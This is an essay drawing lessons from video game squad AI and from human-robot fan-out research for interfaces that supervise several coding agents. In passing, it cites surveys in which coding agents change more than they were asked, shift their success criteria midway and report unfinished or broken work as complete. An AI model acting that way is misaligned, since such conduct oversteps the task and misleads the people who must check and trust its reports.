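# Lessons from video game squad AI for interfaces that direct multiple AI agents

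## What it takes to direct several agents at once

Squad AI is the software that controls a player's companions in a video game and carries out the player's orders. Game designers have worked on it for decades in shooters, role-playing games and strategy games, where one player may lead a single partner or an army. People who work with robots and programming tools now do something similar when they direct agents, which are programs or robots that pursue a task over many steps without being told each one. A supervisor is the person who directs several agents and is responsible for the result.

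In *Star Wars: Republic Commando*, a 2005 shooter, the player leads three computer-controlled soldiers. Suppose the squad comes under fire in a corridor that ends in a sealed door. The player points at the door and presses a key, and the squad moves up to blow it open while the player keeps shooting. The player also has to notice if one of the soldiers goes down on the way.

In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes a working day with several coding agents: one fixing a bug, one building a feature, one working on the website and one helping with marketing. Groth read bug reports in a customer support thread and pasted them by hand into a new coding thread. Because the agents could not see each other, Groth also tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code, to keep their work from overlapping.

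Both the player and the developer must divide their attention among several actors that keep going between orders. While they deal with one, another may finish, stall or go wrong. This starts to matter with only a few agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran coding agents side by side. Eight of them usually had three sessions open, and all 14 described coordinating and monitoring the agents as a real burden.

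### The steps of an order

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots as a loop of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and found that the loop needed changes. Planning now included most of the teaching, because a written plan also serves as the agent's instructions, and reviewing the finished work had become a separate stage. For a single order, the loop has seven steps. The supervisor notices a need, chooses an agent and states the order. The agent interprets the order, acts and reports. Then the supervisor checks the result.

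People often fail to notice when an agent needs their attention. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed watched for a stopped spinner, and periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting on an unanswered question. The signals they missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response.

A supervisor can then pick the wrong agent. A player may send a soldier who is pinned down, or a developer may give a job to an agent when another agent is already editing the files it needs. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees found that reconciling such overlaps took longer than doing the jobs one after the other. Sometimes it is better not to use an agent at all. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 59% said they work without one when doing the task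 themselves would be faster or easier.

People leave things out when they give an order. A developer in Park and colleagues' study said of written plans that "some things get compressed, or it fills them in by guessing", and that the gaps become visible only at review.

Games and real work differ most in how orders are interpreted. A shooter's designer decides in advance what pointing at a door can mean, so a single key can serve as a context-sensitive order, one whose meaning depends on what the player is pointing at. A coding agent reads free text and has to do its own grounding, which means linking words such as "that door" or "the login page" to a particular thing. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for stepping in, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. An acknowledgement, a signal showing that an order was received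 and how the agent understood it, can expose the mistake before any work is done. Many developers would welcome something similar, since 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Once a game companion has its order, it often acts by way of a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions that the character runs through to choose its next move. A simple tree for a soldier might try these branches in turn, many times a second:

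1. If a grenade is close, run from it.
2. If there is an order, carry out its next step.
3. If an enemy is in view, shoot.
4. Otherwise, follow the player.

The soldier takes the first branch whose check succeeds. If the first two branches were swapped, the soldier would obey orders even while standing next to a live grenade, so the order of the branches determines when a companion overrides the player's orders. The tree covers only the situations its makers foresaw. *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) reports interviews with 17 people who create characters for commercial games. One described a huge monster that the team had moved to a map built for small creatures. It could not reach players who hid, so it stood there until someone added a special script to lure them out.

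A coding agent built on a language model has no such list of branches for a designer to read, and it tends to fail by doing too much. In the same survey by Wu and colleagues, 54% of developers had stepped in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Park and colleagues found that developers complained of agents changing the criteria for success partway through a job.

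Reports can mislead too. Game designers often give characters "barks", short spoken lines that tell the player what a character is doing. Jacob and colleagues learned that designers also use barks to make characters with simple decision-making seem capable of complex reasoning. This is harmless in a game and may be most of the appeal. The software equivalent is an agent that reports it has finished when parts of the work are missing or broken, a problem that 41% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often ran into.

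So the supervisor has to check the agents' work, which is hard at the volume they produce. Just over half of those developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

### Order size, permission and trust

Order granularity is how much one order covers, from a single movement to a whole plan. *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood's 2004 study of simulated robots searching a maze, shows that the sensible size depends on what the robot can do by itself. Their simplest robot drove straight ahead until it hit something, so users had to set it a string of very short goals. Users could give a distant goal to a robot that could plan around obstacles. Larger orders give the supervisor more free time, but they can take longer to give. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes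 its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing its instructions might take the user just as long.

An autonomy setting determines what an agent may do without asking. It is separate from granularity, so a developer can hand over an entire feature and still require permission for each command. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) compared four levels of automation in a simulation where one person oversaw four unmanned aircraft. At the lowest level, the operator had little help. The next level added a visual timeline, and the one above it also recommended changes to the schedule. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

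How far to open such a setting should depend on calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is at the task. A supervisor who overtrusts an agent leaves it alone with work it cannot do reliably, while one who undertrusts it keeps watching over work it can do. Olsen and Wood saw undertrust on their videotapes, where users often did not believe that a robot would sort out small problems, so they gave it shorter goals.

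Overtrust is harder to establish from a survey, but Wu and colleagues' results point that way. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did this more than people who did not (70% against 43%). Some of these approvals may reflect fatigue with permission prompts rather than trust. Another result casts doubt on the idea that people adjust their trust to the task. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they reported granting, and differences between activities, such as testing or security work, accounted for only 2.1%, though agents are surely not equally reliable at all of these activities. However, the developers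 used different agents on different code, and about 70% of the variation came from neither source.

### How many agents one person can direct

Researchers in human-robot interaction have a simple estimate of fan-out, the number of agents one supervisor can keep usefully busy. The estimate uses two quantities, which *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines formally. Neglect time is the expected time a robot can be ignored before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time a person must spend with the robot to bring it back to its best.

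Olsen and Goodrich reached the estimate by asking what share of the supervisor's time one robot takes up. In each cycle the robot runs alone for its neglect time and then needs attention for its interaction time, so the share is interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that share, which simplifies to:

**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

If a coding agent works acceptably for 12 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 3 minutes of attention (its interaction time), the supervisor can give four other agents 3 minutes each while the first one runs. The fan-out, or number of agents the supervisor can direct, is therefore 12/3 + 1 = 5. If a better agent doubles the neglect time to 24 minutes, fan-out rises to 24/3 + 1 = 9. If a better interface instead halves the interaction time to 1.5 minutes, fan-out also rises to 12/1.5 + 1 = 9. In theory,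 improving the interface can therefore help as much as improving the agent.

Choosing a higher threshold for acceptable work shortens the neglect time, so the supervisor must check on agents more often and the fan-out falls. When agents differ, each one's neglect time must be long enough for the supervisor to attend to all the others. For example, an agent that can run unattended for only 5 minutes does not fit in a team with two others that each need 3 minutes of the supervisor's attention, because attending to those two takes 6 minutes.

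Olsen and Wood tested a variant of the formula in races with cash prizes, where each player had 18 simulated robots and 10 targets to find. They divided activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time, and left out the "+ 1". The result is the number of robots in motion at a given moment. In the example above, the supervisor directs five agents, but only four are working at any time if an agent stands idle while it has the supervisor's attention.

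All the robots in the races had the same controls and differed only in intelligence. Average fan-out was 1.46 for the robot that drove straight ahead, 2.94 for the one that bounced off obstacles and 5.11 for the one that planned. With fewer obstacles, the planning robot's fan-out reached 9.09. Olsen and Wood could not time players' thinking, so they calculated interaction effort from the other two quantities in the formula. It was nearly the same for all three robots, as expected with identical controls if the formula holds. When they shrank the display so that players had to scroll, interaction effort rose by between 25% and 46%.

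### Why the estimate is a ceiling

The formula assumes a perfect timetable, in which each agent needs help at the moment the supervisor comes free. Real agents need help at irregular times, and they queue. Worse, the supervisor may not know that there is a queue. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of waiting to the formula:

**fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If the agents in the example wait an average of one minute in the queue and two minutes before anyone notices them, fan-out drops from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3.

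In the aircraft simulation, the longest delays came from problems that operators failed to notice. These lasted 264 seconds, while aircraft in the queue waited 35 seconds and operators took about 82 seconds on average to solve a problem once they had turned to it. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity under heavy workload by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop was at the most automated level, where the computer fired unless the operator vetoed it. Scheduling recommendations from the software could also make performance worse, because operators who received them became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only 12 people took part, three at each level of automation, so the percentages are rough.

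When a supervisor switches to a robot, its performance may keep falling while the supervisor works out what has been happening, as Crandall and colleagues point out. Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts: monitoring the robots and selecting one, recovering its context, solving its problem, and expressing the command. They expected the first two to grow with the number of robots, so interaction time would not be constant, as it is in the formula. Their data tend to support this. When they sped up the bouncing robots, players could keep fewer of them going. Fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees also had trouble recovering context with coding agents, and on returning to a window could not remember or find the instructions given there.

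The formula also treats agents as independent, but agents that edit the same code affect one another. Of the 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 divided up code and tasks to keep agents separate.

Some errors also go unnoticed. The simple maze robot stops when it hits a rock, which makes the end of its neglect time obvious. Danjou, in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, notes that a stalled coding agent, unlike a drone, merely waits, so a late response does less harm. But a coding agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working, and its true neglect time may have ended long before the supervisor comes back. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) addresses this by separating how long a robot can run by itself from how long the human thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. In its new model, actual fan-out falls further below the upper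 bound as the gap between the two durations grows.

In the worked example, a supervisor who trusts the agents too little, returning every 6 minutes when they could run for 12, can direct three of them instead of five. If the supervisor trusts them too much, leaving them alone for 12 minutes when they go astray after 6, the supervisor nominally directs five, but each agent spends half its unattended time on work that is wrong. Even when trust is well judged, directing as many agents as possible may be a poor goal. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of several operators sharing a set of robots suggests that people may be more effective below full capacity.

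Some supervisors report directing far more agents than this. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, was running five sessions in numbered terminal tabs when VentureBeat described the routine in January 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Cherny as managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and thousands or more on some days. Numbers this large are possible because agents now start and direct other agents. With a fan-out of five at every level, three levels hold 5, 25 and 125 agents, and the human need only deal with the top five. A mistake lower down then reaches the human only if an agent in between notices and reports it.

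## How large an order should be: Republic Commando, Brothers in Arms and Full Spectrum Command

Three games from the early 2000s put the player at different levels of a military chain of command. In *Star Wars: Republic Commando*, a 2005 shooter, the player leads three soldiers. In *Brothers in Arms: Road to Hill 30*, a Second World War shooter from the same year, the player directs one or two small teams. In *Full Spectrum Command*, a training game the US Army first tried in classrooms in 2002, the player commands a company of about 120 soldiers. At each higher level, one order covers more and leaves more for the squad AI to work out.

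### Republic Commando: one key and a few stances

Matt Fillbrandt and Tim Longo, the associate producer and director of *Republic Commando*, told the games site HomeLAN that they wanted "accessible squad gameplay" for a broad audience. They relied mainly on a single key for context-sensitive orders. Activision's *Star Wars Republic Commando User Manual* describes how the key works. Holograms of soldiers mark certain spots in each level. When the player points at one and presses the key, a squadmate goes there and does the job assigned to that spot, such as setting an explosive. If the player points at an enemy instead, the whole squad concentrates its fire on that enemy. If the player points at a fallen squadmate, another one goes to revive him.

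The player therefore chooses only where and when to act, and the game chooses the action and the soldier. In the story the squadmates are a hacker, a marksman and a demolitions expert, but GamesRadar+'s *Star Wars: Republic Commando retrospective* points out that whoever is free takes the job and that all three do every job equally well. This removes the need to choose an agent, one of the steps where a supervisor can go wrong.

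The preview is unusually complete. The hologram marks where the soldier will go, and a line of text at the top of the screen explains what he will do there. A player can still choose badly, but is unlikely to misunderstand the order.

Three keys each set a general stance for the whole squad. Search and Destroy sends the squad ahead to attack whatever it meets, though it waits if it gets too far in front. Form Up gathers the squad behind the player. Secure Area makes the squad fight its way to a chosen place and stay there. A fourth key cancels all assignments to marked spots.

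The stances guide what squadmates do between orders. When the player sends one soldier to a marked spot, the others keep to Search and Destroy, which is also the default when the player has given no orders. Squadmates leave a marked spot once it is no longer useful. Outside combat, they revive each other and go to healing stations without an order. In the fan-out estimate, the key shortens interaction time and the stances lengthen neglect time. A stance is looser than a standing order, which is a rule set in advance that applies whenever its condition is met.

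### Brothers in Arms: a cursor for each team

Randy Pitchford, president of the developer Gearbox, described a different aim in GameSpot's *Brothers in Arms* (2005), an interview from the week the game came out. He wanted players to stop managing each man and start "giving general intent to your fireteam leaders". Gearbox discarded several prototypes along the way and hired a retired army colonel, John Antal, to teach its developers how squad leaders make decisions.

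The player usually has a fire team, whose rifles and machine guns keep the enemy's heads down, and an assault team, which closes in. The manual for the game's sequel, *Brothers in Arms: Earned in Blood*, sets out the steps of an order:

1. Select a team.
2. Hold down the command key, which makes a ring appear on the ground.
3. Slide the ring to where the team should go, and release the key.

If the player slides the ring onto an enemy, the ring turns into a red target. The player then releases the key to order the team to fire at that enemy, or presses the fire button before releasing it to order a charge. The player specifies the team, the place or enemy, and how aggressive the team should be. The soldiers find their own cover, protect each other as they move and return fire without an order.

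The cursor previews two of these choices, the team and the action. According to ModDB's *Analyzing the Squad control of Brothers In Arms*, by the developer of another squad game, *Damzel*, the cursor carries a military symbol for the selected team. When the player orders an attack, the target icon swells and then shrinks to a size that shows the enemy's distance.

The ring does not preview the route or the cover each man will choose, so a player who has approved only a destination discovers mistakes in these choices by watching the men move. GameSpot's review of the PC version found the squad AI fairly clever overall, but reported that soldiers occasionally took a strange path or failed to get behind cover properly.

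The game does show the player clearly whether an order is working. An indicator above each enemy group starts red, turns grey as the team's fire pins the group down, and slowly reddens again if the fire stops. The player can use it to judge when to send in the assault team. Another key pauses the fight and shows it from above, with only the enemies the player's character has already seen.

### Full Spectrum Command: a plan on a grid

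van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe the largest orders of the three. The player of *Full Spectrum Command* is a captain whose company consists of three to five platoons. Before the fighting starts, the player fills in a grid called an execution matrix, with a row for each platoon and a column for each phase of the mission. Each cell holds one task, such as clearing a building or moving to a checkpoint. van Lent, Carpenter and colleagues, in *A Tactical and Strategic AI Interface for Real-Time Strategy Games*, list others, including breaching an obstacle and laying smoke. The platoons move on to the next column at a set time or at a "go code", a word that the captain calls over the radio.

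The player then presses "Execute" and watches through the captain's eyes, sometimes from far away. A mission typically lasts between 30 minutes and two hours, during which the player can change the plan with what the Army calls fragmentary orders. The mission fails at once if the captain dies, so running forward to do a job in person is a poor option, whereas in *Republic Commando* it is often a good one because the squad can revive its leader.

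Two layers of software fill in the rest. A "Command AI" divides each platoon's task among smaller and smaller units. A "Control AI" handles reflexes and basic actions, such as taking cover, returning fire and finding a path. The Control AI has to keep up with the game's main loop, which runs at least 30 times a second. The Command AI runs separately and can take longer, so a soldier can duck while the Command AI is still planning the platoon's next move.

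The matrix is a weak preview. It shows which platoon will do what in each phase, but the Command AI divides up a task only when the platoon begins it, so there is no detailed plan to show at planning time. It is also impossible to know in advance how long a task will take. Van Lent, Carpenter and colleagues note that only monitoring can establish when a task has finished. This is a good reason to have go codes, which let the player decide when everyone is ready, so that the plan does not depend on a guess about timing.

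Commanding 120 soldiers is also easier than it sounds, because the player directs at most five platoons and the software directs everyone else. Five is close to the fan-out in the worked example of the coding agents.

### Taking one room

Suppose that enemies hold a ground-floor room with a door on one side and a window facing a yard.

In *Republic Commando*, each order covers a single action, and the player stays within sight of the squad while they carry it out. The player walks up to a door, points at the hologram and presses a key, and the squad breaks in. The player follows, points at the most dangerous enemy and presses the key again, and everyone shoots at that enemy. If a squadmate falls, a third press sends someone to revive him.

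In *Brothers in Arms*, the player would stop at the edge of the yard, order the fire team behind a wall opposite the window, and then order it to fire on the enemies inside. Once the enemies' indicator turned grey, the player would order the assault team to the side of the house and then order it to charge. The player would give four orders in all, and the timing of the last two would matter most.

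In *Full Spectrum Command*, the player writes "clear building" in one platoon's cell of the matrix and perhaps "supporting fire" in another's. When the phase begins, one squad of the first platoon secures the perimeter and the others form an assault unit. The Command AI divides the assault into one task per floor, to be done in sequence, and divides each floor into rooms. A fire team of four gets a defended room, which the player never mentioned and may not know exists. Each soldier in the team gets an order to move to a position that dominates the room. When the room is clear, the team is available for another on the same floor.

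The table sets out who makes the main decisions in each version.

| Decision | Republic Commando | Brothers in Arms | Full Spectrum Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When to go in | Player | Player | Player starts the phase; software decides when each room's turn comes |
| Who goes in | Software | Player picks the team | Player picks the platoon; software picks the squad and fire team |
| Where soldiers take position | Level designer, at marked spots | Player picks the area; software picks the cover | Software |
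| Whom to shoot first | Player, or software if the player gives no target | Player picks the enemy group, or software returns fire | Software |

Giving smaller orders does not always let the player decide more. In *Republic Commando*, the software chooses who goes in, and a level designer chose in advance where they stand at the door. Players of *Brothers in Arms* give larger orders but make more decisions themselves.

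Large orders need a rule for when to give up, which small orders can do without. A *Republic Commando* player can see that an attack is failing and cancel it, but the captain in *Full Spectrum Command* may be several buildings away, so every task includes conditions for abandoning it. If a unit loses too many soldiers, the survivors stop the attack and take cover, and the captain hears over the radio that they have taken heavy casualties. Without such a condition, they might keep attacking until the captain checked on them.

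### What the replies tell the player

John Hancock, the engineer who wrote the squad AI for *Republic Commando*, asked for a lot of recorded dialogue early in the project. In *Star Wars Republic Commando Designer Diary #4*, he explains that clever behaviour would have been wasted if the characters could not express what they were thinking. The work began with a list of about 50 cues, situations that should make a squadmate speak. The writers generally wrote ten variations for each cue so that players would not tire of them, which came to about 1,500 lines across the three squadmates.

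The list more than doubled over the next several months. The squad sounded intelligent by then, but testers could not tell its members apart. The team recast the parts and rerecorded all the dialogue with lines that suited each character. Fixer gives advice, Scorch jokes and Sev is grim. Near the end of the project, the game had more than 180 cues and thousands of lines.

Distinct voices are useful as well as entertaining. The game chooses who carries out an order, so the player needs a way to find out who is going. They can tell from a recognisable voice without looking away from the fight.

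The simplest acknowledgement confirms that the game received an order. In *Brothers in Arms*, the player's own character shouts the order and makes the matching hand signal, so the player knows that the key press registered and which order it triggered. If the character calls for an attack when the player meant to move the team, the player can correct the order at once. But the shout comes from the character giving the order, so the player can't tell from it whether the team can carry the order out.

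In *Republic Commando*, each squadmate has an icon on the screen that changes with the job, and a timer appears above it if the job takes a while. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Retrospective* praises these icons because a player can take in the state of the whole squad in half a second. A timer also gives someone supervising several agents an idea of when to come back.

Spoken reports of events, such as a kill or a newly spotted enemy, show the player that the situation has changed. The radio message about heavy casualties does this too, but it also means that the order is no longer in force. The end of the order is more urgent news, because the captain's platoon is now idle and the enemy still holds the building.

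In some of Hancock's cues, the squad reacts to the player shooting at nothing, getting in the way or countermanding an order (a cue the developers named "PlayerSchizo"). The remark about a countermanded order is partly a joke, but it also shows the player that the squad has noticed the change, which matters if the second order was a mistake. A similar remark from a coding agent could help a developer who returns to a session after an hour and contradicts an earlier instruction they have forgotten.

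After a mission in *Full Spectrum Command*, the player can also replay the fight, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon: what its mission is, how far it has got, how it has divided itself up, how many soldiers it has and how much ammunition is left. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso wanted this feature because complex squad AI makes it hard to see how an order led to its result. Trainees may then feel that their orders have no effect, or blame the software for failures that their own orders caused. Both problems should get worse as orders get larger, because more happens between the order and the result.

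A soldier can report that the platoon secures the perimeter before it assaults the building, but not why, because the software contains the steps of each task without the reasons for them. Early versions also answered questions about squads and fire teams, but the developers removed those answers, partly to keep the captain's attention on platoons and partly because they exposed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. Keeping reports at the same level as orders makes sense for a busy commander. The second reason is more worrying, because the change made trainees less likely to discover that the software was doing something wrong.

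Nobody had tested the explanations when the paper came out. The Army Research Institute evaluated the game as a whole in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it on a course for infantry captains, 60% thought it had high training value and 18% saw little or none. The soldiers rated the behaviour of their own troops in the game as the most important thing to get right.

### The case for one button, and against it

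Critics who loved *Republic Commando* tended to love its command key. Meer (2010), in *If only there were more games like Star Wars*, describes walking into a new area, sizing it up and quickly giving a series of orders that the squad follows exactly. Meer thought other squad games were still hampered by banks of hotkeys and jittery menus. Rock Paper Shotgun agreed about the speed but conceded that the system was "ludicrously over-simplified" next to any shooter that aims for realism.

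An earlier GamesRadar+ preview of an unfinished version was much less favorable. It called the player's command of the squad "basic at best" and complained of having to "laboriously" send each soldier to a healing station that they were all slumped against. In the finished game, squadmates use healing stations by themselves when no one is shooting at them, which made this tedious order largely unnecessary in a way that no improvement to the key could have.

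The charge that the system is basic is stronger. A player who reviewed the game on MobyGames' *Star Wars: Republic Commando* page in 2006 found only two of the stances useful, saw little difference between them and wished for an order to sweep a room. The game arguably had one. Walker (2005), in *Star Wars Republic Commando*, advised readers that if the player points Secure Area at a room full of enemies, the squad goes in and clears it. But the order's name suggests guarding a place, and the circle that previews it shows only where the squad will end up. The interface makes a marked spot clear, but it left this player unaware of what a broader order could do.

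Other orders really were missing. Rock Paper Shotgun asked why a squadmate could snipe from a ledge but not throw grenades from it. The GamesRadar+ retrospective describes players running ahead to do a job themselves because no squad order covered it. GameSpot's reviewer regretted that *Brothers in Arms* had no order for throwing a grenade, although the soldiers sometimes threw them unasked. On a later shooter's forum, the player who started the thread *Contextual commands sound kind of boring* wanted full menus of orders instead of one key.

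*Damzel*'s developer proposed a compromise in which the most common order for each kind of object is the default and holding another key brings up the alternatives. Pointing at a citizen would send the squad to investigate, and the player would have to hold the extra key to order it to fire. The dangerous order therefore takes more effort to give, which seems right whether or not the developer intended it. The same action can also mean different things for different units. Pointing at the ground tells most squads in *Damzel* to move there, but tells a sniper to watch it. Kikizo's interview with Gearbox's Randy Pitchford describes the same idea in a later *Brothers in Arms* game, where one action either moves the assault team or tells the bazooka team to fire.

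These reviews can't establish how good the single key is, because *Republic Commando*'s squad needed few orders. According to GameSpot's review, a player on medium difficulty could get through many fights without using squad orders. Reviewers who praised the interface may have been responding partly to soldiers who acted sensibly on their own.

### Who marks the spots in open-ended work?

The key works because designers prepared the level in advance. According to MobyGames, they fixed every position and gave each a single possible action. Walker mentions three ways through a locked door (disabling the lock, blowing a hole or breaching it as a squad), but designers placed these options there too. They could also test each spot before release, so a player who sees a hologram can be almost sure that the action will work. This approach made the orders less flexible, and when the developers looked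 back on the game in a 2018 episode of the podcast Dev Game Club, they discussed giving players more freedom in how they used the markers.

*Damzel*'s developer bought *Republic Commando* after readers recommended its holograms, but decided they were too static. Most orders in *Damzel* concern people who walk around, so there was no fixed position to mark. *Damzel* instead attaches orders to kinds of things. A designer decides once what pointing at a citizen means, and the order works wherever the citizen goes.

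*Full Spectrum Command* also depends on a library of tasks prepared in advance. "Clear building" is more portable than a marked door because it applies to any building on the map. But developers had to tune the map's network of safe paths by hand, and the tasks followed American doctrine. When the team began adapting the game for Singapore's armed forces, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso found that the difficulty of changing maps and behaviour was probably the software's greatest limitation. Even the American doctrine had caused trouble, because the experts they consulted did not always agree on what it meant.

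In open-ended work, no designer has marked in advance where each order applies, as the holograms do in Republic Commando. Some items are still recognisable enough to have a default order. For a failing test or a bug report, "fix this" is a reasonable one. A team can also write down its procedures for recurring jobs, such as publishing a new version, and let a supervisor call on them by name. These procedures are more like military doctrine than holograms, and like doctrine they need updating whenever the team changes how it works.

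For everything else, the agent would have to suggest which orders make sense. Such a suggestion can look the same as a designer's marker, but nobody has tested it, so the supervisor needs a fuller preview that shows what the agent would change, what it would leave alone and when it would give up. Van Lent, Carpenter and colleagues were working on a version of this for *Full Spectrum Command*, in which planning software would take the mission's objective and fill in the execution matrix in the same format that human players used. A captain could then go through the proposed plan cell by cell before pressing "Execute", but would still need to know how to write such a plan to check that each platoon had the right task.

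## Orders written in advance: Final Fantasy XII and Dragon Age: Origins

In *Final Fantasy XII* (2006) and *Dragon Age: Origins* (2009), the player writes orders that stay in force from one fight to the next, whereas the captain's plan in *Full Spectrum Command* covers a single mission. Both are role-playing games in which a small party explores a fantasy world and fights monsters in real time. The player steers one character, and the others follow lists of rules such as "if an ally is below half health, cast a healing spell". These rules are called gambits in *Final Fantasy XII* and tactics in *Dragon Age*, where the player edits them on a tactics screen.

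Each rule pairs a condition with an action, and the player picks both from menus. Jegged's guide *Gambits* lists the conditions in *Final Fantasy XII*, including the nearest enemy, the ally with the least health, an enemy weak to fire and a group of at least three enemies. Health thresholds run from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. The *Dragon Age* manual, hosted by ManualsOnline, describes the screen for setting these rules as "built around one simple idea": if the condition on the left is true, the character carries out the action on the right. The rules can hardly be misread, because the designers fixed the meaning of every condition in advance.

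### Why the designers gave players the rules

In earlier *Final Fantasy* games, players chose each character's action from a menu. *Final Fantasy XII* was to have continuous fights with no break from exploration, and the producer Hiroaki Kato recalls in PlayStation Blog's *Extended Play* that the team feared these would be too fast to control through menus. Takashi Katano, the lead programmer, said in an interview quoted by Wawro (2017), in *Why Final Fantasy IV was key to FFXII's AI-driven Gambit system*, that picking every command for three or four characters would have spoiled the fun.

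Hiroyuki Ito, who designed the battles, adapted the gambit rules from a simpler version he had used to control enemies in *Final Fantasy IV*. He thought players might enjoy using such rules themselves. According to Kato in We Got This Covered's *Takashi Katano And Hiroaki Kato On Final Fantasy XII*, Ito also wanted to break players' habit of winning easy fights by pressing one button over and over. A gambit list is in effect a simple behaviour tree written by the player instead of the designer.

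The designers of *Dragon Age* wanted to save players from constantly switching between four characters. In Prima Games' *Dragon Age*, lead designer Mike Laidlaw describes ready-made roles that a player can select with one button. A "defender", for example, draws enemies away from the mages. Players who want more control can edit the individual rules.

Both games limit the rules a player can write. A character in *Final Fantasy XII* starts with a few slots and can unlock up to 12. The original release also handed out conditions gradually, but the 2017 remaster, *The Zodiac Age*, sells them all very early, according to Prima Games' *Get Started in Final Fantasy XII*. In *Dragon Age*, characters gain slots through a skill, according to Dragon Age Wiki's *Combat Tactics*, so players must choose between longer lists and other things a character could learn. These limits give newcomers time to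 learn, but a player who knows which rule is missing may have no slot for it.

### How a character reads the list

The two games read their lists in much the same way. In the forum thread *Dragon Age Tactics*, one player explains the procedure to another whose rules kept misfiring:

1. The character finishes an action and is ready for the next.
2. The game checks the top rule. If its condition is true and the action is possible, the character performs it and the game ignores the rest of the list.
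3. Otherwise, the game checks the next rule down, and so on.
4. When the action ends, the game starts again from the top.

A rule applies only if its action is possible. A warrior whose top rule is to bash the nearest enemy with a shield can't do so while the move recharges, so the game skips that rule and the warrior makes an ordinary attack.

The list also reacts with a delay. If an ally drops below half health just after the healer starts to swing a sword, the healer finishes the swing before healing. The Dragon Age Toolset Wiki's *Custom AI* describes the same timing for characters with custom scripts, who receive a signal to choose another action when their current command ends.

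The games differ in how a player overrides the rules. In *Final Fantasy XII*, a direct order takes priority over every gambit. Chard, Garripoli and Garvin explain in *Battle System* that the player can open a menu and flip between characters to give each one a command. Afterwards the character goes back to following its gambit list. The player can also switch off one gambit or all of them.

In *Dragon Age*, taking control of a character switches off that character's tactics, while the rest of the party keep theirs. GameBanshee's *Dragon Age* reports Laidlaw's explanation that nothing is worse than steering someone who "keeps trying to do things that you don't want to do". Switching tactics off prevents this conflict, but a player who takes over the healer to cast one spell must also remember to heal, because the healing rule no longer runs. In *Final Fantasy XII*, the player can order the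 spell and leave the healing to the character's list of rules.

### Three rules in the wrong order

Suppose that Penelo, the party's healer in *Final Fantasy XII*, has three gambits:

1. Ally below half health: cast Cure.
2. Nearest enemy: attack.
3. Fallen ally: use a Phoenix Down, an item that revives.

A wolf knocks out Vaan and turns on Basch, who still has 80% of his health. When Penelo is ready to act, her first rule doesn't apply, because the only injured ally still standing is above half health. Her second rule applies because the wolf is in view, so she attacks it. The game then checks the list from the top again and gets the same result.

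While an enemy is in view, the first or second rule always applies, so the game never reaches the third. Penelo revives Vaan only after the last enemy is dead, too late for him to help in the fight. Players in the *Dragon Age* thread warn that in their game, too, no rule below "attack the nearest enemy" runs during a fight.

The fix is to move the attack to the bottom:

1. Fallen ally: use a Phoenix Down.
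2. Ally below half health: cast Cure.
3. Nearest enemy: attack.

Now Penelo revives Vaan at the next opportunity, heals him if he gets up with less than half his health, and then attacks the wolf. Putting revival before healing gets the party its third fighter back sooner, but Basch might fall while Penelo is busy with Vaan. Chard and colleagues recommend revival first, then healing, then curing ailments, and attacking last.

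The wording of a condition can also keep a rule from running. Chard and colleagues write their revival rule with the condition "Ally: any", but Jegged describes that condition as covering only living party members and lists a separate one for fallen members. If Jegged is right, the revival rule would never run even at the top of the list, and a player would reasonably suspect the order of the rules. *Dragon Age* seems to have lacked a condition that checks for a dead ally, since an add-on on Nexus Mods provides one.

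Two rules in one list can also undo each other. The player who started the *Dragon Age* thread had told the warrior Alistair to switch to a bow when an enemy was far away and to a sword when one was close. With enemies at both distances, Alistair stood still and swapped weapons endlessly. Presumably, the game skipped the rule for whichever weapon he already held and applied the other one.

### When two sensible lists clash

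On the harder settings of *Dragon Age*, some mage spells also hurt the caster's own party. Suppose Alistair has the rule "if an enemy attacks an ally, taunt", which makes enemies attack him instead. The mage Morrigan has the rule "if three or more enemies are close together, cast Fireball at them".

Both rules are reasonable. Players in the thread recommend the taunt for Alistair and a rule like Morrigan's for mages, though they warn against using the mage rule with spells that can hit allies. Morrigan's rule goes wrong more often the better Alistair's works, because his taunt draws the enemies into a crowd around him. The crowd meets the condition in her rule, and she burns Alistair along with the enemies.

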